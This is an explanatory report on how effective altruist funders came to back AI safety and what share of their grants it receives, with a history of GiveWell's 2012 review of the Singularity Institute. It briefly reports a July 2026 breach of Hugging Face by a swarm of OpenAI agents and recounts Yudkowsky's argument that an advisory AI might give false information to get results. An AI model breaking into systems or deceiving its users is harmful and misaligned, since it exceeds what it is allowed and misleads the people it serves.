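# Effective altruist funding for AI safety: how it began and why most grant money has gone to other causes

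## Who gives the money and what it supports

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good per dollar or hour. It took shape about fifteen years ago and, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), has no leader or spokesperson. Its donors range from people who pledge a tenth of their salary to a few billionaires. Since about 2015, some of them have funded work on the risks of advanced AI, but as a group they have given more to bed nets, vaccines and other health programmes in poor countries.

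Effective altruists call a problem area that a funder chooses to work on a *cause*, and most of their causes fall into three groups. Global health is the best established. The largest funder connected with the movement is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) lists a recent grant of $6.3 million to Helen Keller International, a charity that will give infants in Burkina Faso the antibiotic azithromycin twice a year. Health campaigns there already hand out vitamin A, so adding azithromycin costs little. In a large randomised trial, mass doses of the drug cut child deaths by roughly 14%.

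Grants for farm animals mostly pay for campaigns that press companies to improve conditions for the animals in their supply chains. Coefficient Giving (2025) names the Humane America Animal Foundation as one grantee, which chooses other recipients and passes the money on to them.

The remaining group is catastrophic risk, meaning events that could endanger billions of people, such as an engineered pandemic or a disaster with advanced AI. Funding for this group has recently become very large. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving calls this its largest AI safety grant ever.

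Coefficient Giving sorts its work into two portfolios. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios*, staff judge a catastrophic-risk grant by roughly how much it lowers the chance of an event that endangers billions of people. They judge a global health and wellbeing grant by how much health or wellbeing it adds, and they rely more on evidence and track record. Efforts to prevent a catastrophe are hard to learn from because success means that nothing happens. The health and wellbeing portfolio covers malaria, housing reform, scientific research and farm animal welfare, so a total for "global health and wellbeing" may include grants for animals.

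### What AI safety grants buy

AI safety, as funders use the term, covers research, policy work and training that aim to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

Technical researchers work on alignment, which means trying to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on control, which means finding ways to stop a system from doing serious harm if alignment fails. Resolution will do alignment research. Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on control, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving has been urging its strongest grantees to ask for bigger budgets for staff and computing time, which are much of what such a laboratory needs. They need the money partly because some of the people Coefficient Giving wants in the field could earn millions of dollars a year at an AI company.

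The use of such a laboratory became clear in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) quotes Alexander Berger, the chief executive, as saying that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Coefficient Giving funds such infrastructure, so Berger is not a neutral source.

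Some safety research also makes AI products better. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that interpretability research (reading a model's internal workings) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers) have both improved performance without solving alignment. The criticism is hard to deny for human feedback, because AI companies use the method to train their chatbots. It applies less to an outside investigation of a breach.

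Policy work means studying what governments might require of AI developers, giving officials the facts they need, and sometimes lobbying. It also includes measuring AI progress. Coefficient Giving is renewing its support for Epoch AI, which publishes data on the pace of that progress, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four. Technical work like Redwood's may also end up serving governments. Berger told Smith that several governments have set up AI safety institutes, but that the institutes have had a hard time keeping staff. He sees room for donors to build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and regulators could hire those experts later.

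Funders also support training for people entering the field. In 2019 some students connected with a Stanford group on existential risk wanted to run a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy gave them $250,000. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The programme, now called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), takes several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and admits 4–7% of applicants, as Berger recounts in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). By MATS's own count, over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security, but this figure doesn't show how many would have done so without the programme.

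### Owners, advisers and collectors

Some of the funders in this history give their own money, some advise people who do, and some collect money from many donors. Several do more than one of these.

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple have committed to spend the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. When they began to think seriously about giving, most people told them to follow their passions. That advice "didn't get us very far", Tuna said in an interview with Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy. They set up a research project with GiveWell instead of hiring their own foundation staff.

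GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, looks for health programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar. It advises large donors and also collects donations from the public. In 2025 it committed $418 million in grants, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

The joint project grew into Coefficient Giving. An entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, says it was called GiveWell Labs in 2011, the Open Philanthropy Project from 2014, and Open Philanthropy from around the end of 2019. It became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 and took its present name on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that for most of its history it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Many outsiders thought the two were the same organization,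 and by 2025 it wanted other donors to see that they could join. "Open" had also stopped fitting, because the early staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but this practice ended as the organization grew.

When Coefficient Giving took its new name, it turned its internal programmes into funds that outside donors can pay into. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, of which over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. It now collects money as well as advising donors, though roughly four-fifths of the money still comes from Tuna and Moskovitz.

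The adviser is formally separate from the owners, but people from both sit on the board of managers. Tuna chairs it, and the other members are Moskovitz, Hassenfeld and Berger, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. Tuna is also on GiveWell's board (GiveWell 2017).

The other three funders are smaller. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has organised rounds of grants since 2019, mostly to reduce existential risk from AI. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors, designing their giving plans and recommending grants, but it also runs some funds of its own. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the movement. It collects money from donors and gives it to individuals, independent researchers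 and new projects, usually in grants of $5,000 to $200,000.

Adding these organisations' totals together can count the same money more than once. Money that Good Ventures supplies, on Coefficient Giving's advice, for a programme that GiveWell recommends may appear in all three totals. Not every funder is comfortable with the effective altruist label. Berger told Smith that it "has a lot of baggage at this point" and that many of his staff come from outside the movement, though he added that Coefficient Giving funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

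### Three tests for a cause

Most donors start from a cause they already care about. Coefficient Giving tries to choose the cause on its merits and only then looks for grantees, on the theory that fields differ in cost-effectiveness as widely as the charities within them. It applies three tests, which stand in for the thing it would like to measure directly, good done per dollar:

- *Importance*: how many individuals the problem affects, and how deeply.
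- *Neglectedness*: how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts.
- *Tractability*: how much further progress philanthropic money can bring about.

Coefficient Giving used lead poisoning as the worked example when it announced its new name. About 1 million deaths a year are attributable to lead, similar to the toll from malaria or tuberculosis. Before 2024, donors spent only $10–15 million a year on the problem, less than 1% of the funding for either disease. Evidence from Bangladesh suggests the problem is tractable. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric there, the country's food safety authority acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

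A given grant expands a neglected field more than a well-funded one. An extra $1 million increases funding for a $12.5 million field by 8%. In a field a hundred times larger, the increase is only 0.08%, and somebody has probably funded the best projects already. This reasoning also limits funding for causes widely seen as important. When asked why Coefficient Giving does not spend more on American democracy, Berger told Smith that it is "not as neglected".

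The scores for AI depend much more on judgement. Berger says the original case for importance rested on a low probability of a very big outcome. Jacobin grants the importance for the sake of argument but says that AI safety fails the other two tests. It argues that nobody has a robust technical plan for making AI safe, and that the field is not neglected when its leading company, Anthropic, has just opened a share offering at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion.

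The part of this argument about neglectedness misapplies Coefficient Giving's test, which counts philanthropic money for the problem. People who buy Anthropic's shares are paying for AI that the company can sell. Still, AI companies employ safety researchers, so counting only philanthropy understates the work being done on safety.

The stronger objection is that AI safety work may not be tractable. Berger writes in the 2025 letter that he was at first sceptical that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. By early 2025 his organisation had concluded that more capable models were making safety experiments more productive, and that the field now lacked money and trained people but no longer lacked useful research directions. This is a claim that researchers can make progress, which doesn't require a finished plan.

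### From idea to payment

A grant at Coefficient Giving usually starts when a staff member notices a promising person or organisation. Open calls for applications are the exception. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages, though some funds skip the first.

1. *Strong interest.* The investigator talks to the potential grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues, who say whether the idea merits more time.
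2. *Investigation.* The investigator studies the plan, the likely obstacles and what the grantee would do with larger or smaller sums. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time.
3. *Conditional approval.* Senior staff read a fuller case and decide, often within two weeks.
4. *Formal approval.* The body that will actually pay carries out legal checks and approves the grant.
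5. *Evaluation and close.* The investigator checks in from time to time, commonly every six months, and investigates again if the grant is up for renewal.

The fourth stage exists because the company that employs most of the staff generally does not pay grants itself. It sends a recommendation to an entity that holds money, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which a donor proposes grants). That entity can legally refuse, but more than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been funded, so in practice the decision is made at stage three. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 days for a university abroad.

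This procedure has since become shorter for AI grants. A typical one now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

Yearly funding totals can differ by tens of millions of dollars depending on whether they count commitments, which are promises of money often spread over several years, or payments, which are money already sent. For example, Epoch AI's $68 million covers three years. Counting commitments puts all of it in the year it was promised, while counting payments would put about $23 million in that year if the money went out in equal yearly parts.

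A funder may also commit money before all the grantees are chosen, as Coefficient Giving did in July 2026 when it raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for that year to $1 billion. It has also promised the Against Malaria Foundation a gift with no fixed amount. The foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the charity will receive any shares that Coefficient Giving gets from investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, a gift that "will not produce cash for some time". "Committed" has a different meaning when applied to a grantee's funds. In Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, "formally committed" funds are those that the grantee has spent or has signed an agreement to spend.

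Accounts differ on where most effective altruist money goes. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November 2026 that the movement currently emphasizes AI safety most, but that global health has received much more money for many years. Two weeks later, Jacobin reported that nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in grants for 2025 went to long-term risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, while about $150 million went to global health and development. Both may be right, because Robinson was describing the whole movement over many years, while Jacobin was describing one funder in one year and using a category somewhat wider than AI safety. AI safety has received less than half of the movement's money, but that may no longer be true.

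## How much goes to AI safety, and how to count it

AI safety received about 26% of Coefficient Giving's money in 2024 and about 35% in 2025, and its share for 2026 will probably be near 40%. Across all the funders connected with effective altruism, the share in 2025 was lower, between a fifth and a little over a quarter, mostly because GiveWell gives nothing to AI. Most of the money still went to other causes, but at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, no other cause was clearly ahead of AI safety by 2025. A single decision about health grants in July 2026 probably kept AI safety below half of Coefficient Giving's budget for that year.

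The figures below for Coefficient Giving from 2024 onwards come from its own announcements. The 2017–2023 figure and the 2024 figures for two smaller funds come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI risk is a common topic. The post adds up grants from the funders' public records.

| Year | Funder | To AI safety | All giving | Share | What the AI figure includes |
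|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2023 | Open Philanthropy | $336M | $2.8B | 12% | Published grants to reduce risks from advanced AI |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $168M | about $650M | 26% | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | up to 35% | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | over $1B (forecast) | about $2.4B (estimate) | about 42% | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
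| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2M | $19.9M | 66% | Grants to reduce risks from advanced AI |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $29.4M | $34.2M | 86% | Grants to organisations that work mainly on AI |
| 2024 | Long-Term Future Fund | $4M | $5.4M | 74% | Grants to reduce risks from advanced AI |
| 2025 | GiveWell | $0 | $418M | 0% | GiveWell funds only health and development |

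### Coefficient Giving, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people and helping new organisations start). Open Philanthropy's *Press Kit* puts everything it directed that year at more than $640 million. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, rounds the total to about $650 million, which makes the AI safety share 26%. The organisation sent about half as much, $87 million, to charities that GiveWell recommends, according to Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*.

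In 2025 the AI figure more than doubled to $351 million, while total giving grew by over 50% to just above $1 billion, so the AI share was at most 35%. Moore estimates that about 35% of the organisation's money went to global health that year and about 10% to farm animals, so AI safety and global health received roughly equal amounts.

The share going to AI safety depends heavily on how broadly AI safety is defined. Coefficient Giving reports that its technical AI safety team alone gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Those amounts are about 7% and 16% of the totals. Moore uses a much wider category, all work on catastrophic risks, and puts it at about half of the 2025 total, or some $500 million. Subtracting the $351 million for AI and $65 million for biosecurity leaves roughly $84 million. Some of this may be AI policy, which Coefficient Giving doesn't mention in its description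 of the $351 million. If all of it is AI policy, AI's share of the 2025 total would rise to about 43%.

Jacobin's figure for long-term risks in 2025, nearly $490 million, is close to Moore's. But Jacobin's total is smaller, so long-term risks make up a larger share of it, 58%. That total may leave out money from donors other than Good Ventures.

There is no full-year total for 2026 yet. Smith's report that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion looks too low. The organisation expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, has promised $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, and had already given more than $150 million to biosecurity by the time of its announcement. These add up to more than $2.15 billion. In late August, Berger told Smith that spending so far was more than twice the previous year's. If he meant the whole of the previous year, the organisation had passed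 $2 billion by then.

Funding for the remaining programmes has to be estimated. Moore's shares for 2025 imply about $150 million for farm animals and hard-to-classify work combined. Another $84 million or so went to other catastrophic risks. If these amounts stay level, the total for 2026 is about $2.4 billion and AI safety's share is about 42%.

A second calculation gives nearly the same total. Coefficient Giving initially set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, which GiveWell (2025) reported would probably be a little over 10% of Coefficient Giving's total giving that year. That implies a planned budget of around $1.6 billion. Replacing the $175 million with $1 billion raises the budget to about $2.4 billion.

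Both estimates are rough. Coefficient Giving says it is also giving significantly more to farm animal welfare this year, which would lower AI's share. But AI commitments could go well past $1 billion. In August alone they came to $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

AI safety's share of the 2026 budget depends heavily on the $1 billion for GiveWell. If GiveWell had received only the original $175 million, the total would be about $1.6 billion and AI safety would take over 60% of it. Coefficient Giving calls the increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". It made the increase mainly because it expects more money from Good Ventures and other donors later.

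According to Berger, the split also reflects less closely than it once did what Open Philanthropy's leaders would recommend if they were free to choose. He estimates that funders other than Good Ventures, who have their own priorities, supplied about 15% of the money in 2024. For example, the Lead Exposure Action Fund raised $104 million from several donors to spend on lead poisoning over four years, and Open Philanthropy could not have moved that money to AI.

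### Why other counts are lower

The 12% in the table's first row looks hard to reconcile with 26% only a year later. It comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which counts $336 million for AI safety out of about $2.8 billion that Open Philanthropy had donated since 2017. The post's later version includes new data for 2024, but the 12% does not cover that year, since the sentence giving the figure was already in the version of 2 January 2024, whose data ended with 2023.

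The 12% is an average over seven years, and little was spent on AI safety in the early ones. The post cites one estimate that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017, and another that effective altruists spent about $40 million in 2019. Even in 2023, Open Philanthropy's AI grants totaled only about $46 million.

The counts for 2024 conflict. The post's count, made from grant data in January 2025, was $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving now reports $168 million for the same year, about $104 million more.

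Part of the gap comes from grants that the database leaves out. Berger writes that it generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures, because Open Philanthropy did not want to take undue credit for their grants. He calls the database "an increasingly inaccurate picture of our overall work" and says the organisation might retire it. But the omission can't explain the whole gap. Fifteen percent of the 2024 total is just under $100 million, which would not quite make up the difference even if all of it had gone to AI, and some went to lead poisoning and other causes.

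The rest probably comes from late publication and from where Open Philanthropy files its grants. An analyst who downloads the records in January will miss any grant approved in the autumn but not yet posted. AI work is also spread across several programmes. Berger's review of 2024 describes separate teams for technical safety and for governance and policy. It places BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses about AI, under a team that builds capacity to deal with catastrophic risks in general. A new forecasting programme also paid for AI safety projects. Counting only the grants filed under AI leaves out much of the training.

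Whether to count training depends on what a donor wants to know. The narrow figure is better for measuring how much research is happening, since a course for beginners produces no research that year. But the course should count towards AI's share of the budget, because the money could have bought bed nets instead. That share is what matters for dividing a budget, so the $168 million is the better figure here, though only Coefficient Giving can check it.

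Large multi-year grants can also make the yearly totals jump around. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The LessWrong post, which warns about this problem, counts the full sum in 2021. A few grants can have this effect because they are much larger than the rest. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, but the average was $1.67 million.

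The same thing is happening on a larger scale in 2026. The grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI add about $138 million to the commitments, but if the money is paid out evenly, only about $58 million will go out in the first year. Some health grants may also run for several years, so it isn't clear how much this distorts AI's share, but it does mean AI safety groups will have much less than $1 billion to spend this year.

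Funders also sometimes promise money that never arrives or that recipients have to give back. The Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX funded, made about $32 million in AI safety grants between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November. The post that gives the $32 million figure leaves out grants made after the beginning of August, because recipients had to return many of them in the bankruptcy, and it warns that even this figure may be too high.

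Funding totals come out too high when the same money is counted twice. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 and gave it $3.1 million in 2023, so the post subtracts these grants before adding the two funders' totals. Government figures can also include philanthropic money. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million came from Open Philanthropy.

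These sums are small next to the overlap in global health funding in 2026. GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion this year, with much of the money coming from Coefficient Giving. Adding the two organisations' totals could therefore count most of a billion dollars of global health funding twice, which would make AI safety's share look much smaller than it is.

Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding came to roughly $855 million by the end of 2025, made up of $336 million up to 2023, $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. The organisation had recommended over $4 billion in grants for all causes between 2011 and early 2025, and it directed another $1 billion in 2025 under its new name. AI safety therefore received around 17% of the total. The true share is probably a little higher, because the figure up to 2023 counts only published grants. If the forecast for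 2026 holds, the organisation will commit more to AI safety that year than in all previous years combined.

### Funders with other priorities

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly funds AI safety. In its 2025 round it recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations, including about $29 million (86%) for AI and about $2.6 million for biosecurity, the next largest area. The 86% is based on classifying grantees by what their websites describe, and some of them work on more than one problem. The share ranges from 82% if only the clear cases are counted to 89% if every organisation that does some AI work is included.

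AI's share of the fund's grants was about two-thirds in 2024, according to the LessWrong post. A different person classified the grants that year, so part of the rise may reflect a difference in judgement, but several of the fund's long-standing grantees have also switched to working mainly on AI. These switches make AI funding harder to define than a table suggests, because a group that studied nuclear war when it received its first grant may work mainly on AI by its third.

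GiveWell directs no money to AI safety, and it is large enough to pull down the movement's average. Moore's memo for Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, covers more than 70 organisations that raise or direct donations. He finds that they moved about $1.2 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving moved about 80% of the money he counts. About half of the 2025 money went to global health, 30% to catastrophic risks (up from about 20% in 2024) and 10% to farm animals.

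Moore describes these shares as a rough look, made with help from the AI model Claude, and the figures behind them are not public. The shares are at least consistent with one another. Outside Coefficient Giving, catastrophic risks received about $100 million in both 2024 and 2025. That was about 20% of the 2024 total but about 10% of the 2025 total, because GiveWell's donors gave so much more in 2025. The smaller share therefore doesn't show that other donors were losing interest in AI.

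GiveWell's total also depends on when the money is counted. Moore's figure for 2025 is about $490 million, well above the $418 million in the table, even though it excludes any money from Coefficient Giving. Moore counts donations when an organisation receives them, while GiveWell's $418 million counts grants when it approves them, so money received but not yet granted appears only in Moore's total.

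### A total across funders

A cautious minimum for 2025 is $380 million, made up of $351 million from Coefficient Giving and $29 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The two sums hardly overlap, since Tuna and Moskovitz supply most of Coefficient Giving's money and Tallinn supplies most of the Fund's. The total leaves out several other funders. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit interested in AI misuse and the welfare of AI systems, gave perhaps $30 million. A handful of smaller funds together gave about $30 million.

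These funders' totals add up to about $550 million if Coefficient Giving's own figure is replaced with the roughly $400 million of grants listed by its AI fund and its general fund for catastrophic risks. This is almost certainly too high, because some of the general fund's grants are not for AI, and some of the smaller funds pass money to one another, so some money is counted twice.

So the total for 2025 was between $380 million and $550 million. That is 19% to 28% of the movement's money, using Moore's figure of $2 billion. The range is consistent with his figure of 30% for all catastrophic risks, which includes biosecurity.

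The range for 2024 is proportionally wider. The LessWrong post's total is $111 million, or about $88 million without the money from the National Science Foundation, OpenAI and a fund set up by AI companies. Using Coefficient Giving's later figure for Open Philanthropy raises the $88 million to about $193 million. These totals are 7% and 16% of Moore's $1.2 billion, and the higher figure is more credible because it includes unpublished grants.

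A digest of AI safety funders that circulated in 2026 forecasts a much larger total for that year, around $1.8 billion. The firmest part of the forecast is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. About $250 million would come from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and is not an effective altruist funder. Another $350 million would come through Longview, but that figure is based on doubling the growth in the first half of the year, and a few wealthy donors could easily make the second half different.

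If the funders outside Coefficient Giving gave the same amounts in 2026 as in 2025, the movement would give about $3.4 billion, and at least 30% of it would go to AI safety. If the forecasts for Longview and Macroscopic also come true, the share would be closer to 40%.

None of these totals includes safety research that AI companies pay for themselves. The LessWrong post estimated this at about $32 million a year for four companies in 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, by multiplying guesses about the size of their safety teams by the cost of an employee. Which donors are included matters even more for the total across all causes. Moore counts only money for charities that an evaluator focused on impact has backed. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, moved about $300 million in 2025, but only about $180 million of it met that condition. Governments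 and other foundations also pay for many of the health programmes that effective altruists support. Including all their money would make AI safety's share tiny, but that share would no longer measure what effective altruist funders chose.

### The squeeze on global health that went away

In 2025 a contributor to the EA Forum compiled historical grants by cause, because the best available summary dated from 2022. In the first version, effective altruist grantmaking seemed to have fallen steadily since FTX collapsed, and growth in funding for AI and other long-term causes seemed to be reducing funding for global health in 2025.

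The evidence for the squeeze was weak from the start. GiveWell's records seemed complete only through June, so the compiler dropped later grants and doubled the rest to estimate the year's total. A reader pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million in 2025, about $155 million more than this estimate. Another compared 2022 with 2024, for which the records were fuller, and found that global health grants fell by 9% and grants for long-term risks by 13%, so global health had held up slightly better.

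The figures for AI were also incomplete, because Open Philanthropy's database seemed to be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Both causes were undercounted by unknown amounts, so nobody could tell which was gaining on the other.

The compiler then added funders such as Founders Pledge and Longview, and raised Open Philanthropy's figures for 2024 and 2025 to allow for unpublished grants. After these changes, the graph no longer showed an overall decline or a drop in GiveWell's grants, which held steady, and the compiler withdrew some of the original observations. GiveWell's share had still fallen, because its funding had not grown as fast as the movement's as a whole. The figures before 2024 still left out unpublished grants, so some of the growth after 2023 in the revised graph comes only from the change of method.

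Later figures make it look even less likely that AI safety funding has reduced the amount of money going to other causes. According to Moore, the money that GiveWell directed from donors other than Coefficient Giving rose from about $200 million in 2024 to about $490 million in 2025. Cuts to government aid may have prompted donors to give more, though Moore says he is unsure how much of the rise the cuts explain. Coefficient Giving's own support for GiveWell's recommendations is set to grow elevenfold, from $87 million in 2024 to a promised $1 billion in 2026, while its AI safety commitments are on course to grow about sixfold over the same period.

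## Deciding to enter the cause, 2012 to 2016

In May 2012 GiveWell declined to recommend the best-known charity working on AI risk. Four years later the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell, made AI risk a major priority. Holden Karnofsky wrote the case for both decisions. In between, he changed his mind about some of the arguments about AI risk, but he was influenced most by a new explanation of why so few experts had endorsed them.

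### The Singularity Institute and its backers

The charity was the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its best-known researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Institute argued that someone might build a machine vastly smarter than people within the next 20 to 100 years, and that such a machine would pursue whatever goal its programmers had given it and people would be unable to stop it. Most possible goals leave out nearly everything humans value, so the Institute wanted to work out in advance how to specify a safe one, which it called "Friendly".

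Few donors paid for this work. Karnofsky (2012) reports in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the Institute had a budget of $541,080 for 2009 and lost $118,803 to theft that year, equal to more than a fifth of its budget. Jaan Tallinn was a major donor. The investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil also supported the Institute, but Karnofsky doubted that either accepted its argument. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which fits badly with a belief that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky thought they might be supporting the Institute because of its conference, the Singularity Summit.

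Karnofsky first heard the Institute's ideas in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (September 2016), he recalled finding the subject fascinating but feeling unqualified to judge it. He gave most weight to the Institute's lack of endorsements from people with relevant expertise. In June 2010, two years before the critical review, he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor.

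GiveWell couldn't have recommended the Institute in any case, because it was looking for proven programmes that could absorb more money. This changed in September 2011, when it announced GiveWell Labs, a project that could consider any giving opportunity. Readers were also asking about the Institute more often. Karnofsky had interviewed its staff in February 2011, and he also had a long exchange with its donor, Tallinn, which GiveWell published (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). They discussed what research on such a distant technology could achieve. Tallinn wanted the Institute to develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut a machine down if it behaved unexpectedly, though he admitted that their value was hard to assess. Karnofsky compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet, or even the computer, existed.

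### The 2012 review

By 2012 Karnofsky no longer thought that his doubts came from a layman's misunderstanding. He had read most of the Institute's publications and talked at length with its supporters, none of whom had clearly answered his three objections. He posted the objections on LessWrong, where most of the Institute's supporters would see them.

One of Karnofsky's objections was that a machine with a "Friendly" goal would still be extraordinarily dangerous. He imagined that the Institute had built one, had a formal argument for its safety, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers have spent decades trying to prove that systems are secure and still find mistakes in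 the proofs. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, agreed that the task was very hard and replied that the Institute had always said so. If he was right, this objection didn't count against the Institute unless somebody had a safer approach.

Karnofsky distinguished between a *tool*, which works out the best action and shows it to a person, and an *agent*, which also carries it out. Google Maps is a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky argued that almost all software can run this way, so a highly intelligent machine probably could too, and people could then use it to help design a safe agent. He thought that by concentrating on agents, the Institute was encouraging a more dangerous approach than the one programmers already took.

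Yudkowsky replied that a lot of software acts without human approval, such as stability control in cars and trading programs that place orders in microseconds. He also argued that a tool could be dangerous. If it recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people might be unable to check the claim, and a machine designed to give whatever advice led to good results might sometimes give false information to achieve them. Muehlhauser added that even if six teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent. Karnofsky had already considered this possibility in his review. He expected that programmers reckless enough to release an agent in a race for power would ignore any theory of how to make it safe, so he thought the remedy was to stop them from releasing it.

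Yudkowsky's side of this argument has held up better. AI companies now build agents because customers want software that finishes a task for them. The swarm that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was made up of agents.

Karnofsky's remaining objection to the theory was that the Institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump from specialised programs to a machine that outdoes people at everything. He expected specialised programs to change the world first and leave people much better prepared. He also thought programmers might make machines safe as part of making them useful, since a program that does what nobody wants isn't useful. He saw a more than 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would end up irrelevant. Muehlhauser answered that the Institute wanted a team of specialists who could judge, among other things, which research would stay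 relevant as the technology changed, and that such a team would be useful whether or not the jump was sudden.

The review criticised the Institute as an organisation at least as harshly. According to the review, the Institute had few impressive achievements or endorsements, it avoided tests that might have shown it was failing, and its staff seemed to think themselves unusually rational without much evidence. They spent a lot of time on blog posts and rationality training, which had little obvious connection to building safe AI. Muehlhauser read a draft and accepted most of the criticism of the Institute's past competence. In the comments under Muehlhauser (2012), *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, he said that the Institute was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit its accounts.

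Supporters had often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of preventing human extinction would justify a donation. Under this argument, which philosophers call Pascal's Mugging, a donor would have to pay anyone who promised a big enough prize, however improbable. Karnofsky rejected it, and so did the Institute's most prominent people. They thought the probability of a disaster was substantial, so their case didn't depend on a tiny chance.

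GiveWell therefore declined to recommend the Institute. Karnofsky said that withholding money from it would probably do more for its mission than giving. He said donors who cared about human extinction could put their money in a donor-advised fund and wait for a better organisation. He considered the wider cause of reducing the risk of global catastrophes relatively promising, and GiveWell Labs planned to investigate it.

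### Why the experts were silent

Karnofsky gave less weight to the detailed objections than to the experts' silence. He assumed an important topic would have a community of experts, and that if computer scientists ignored the Institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to write down. His best guess was that these were related to the difference between tools and agents.

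He first tested this assumption by accident, when GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013 and he met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in the Institute's topics, or afraid of looking unserious, but had no particular reasons for dismissing the risks. He also kept in contact with the Institute, and in October 2013 he took two science advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, to meet its leaders. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is a transcript of that meeting.

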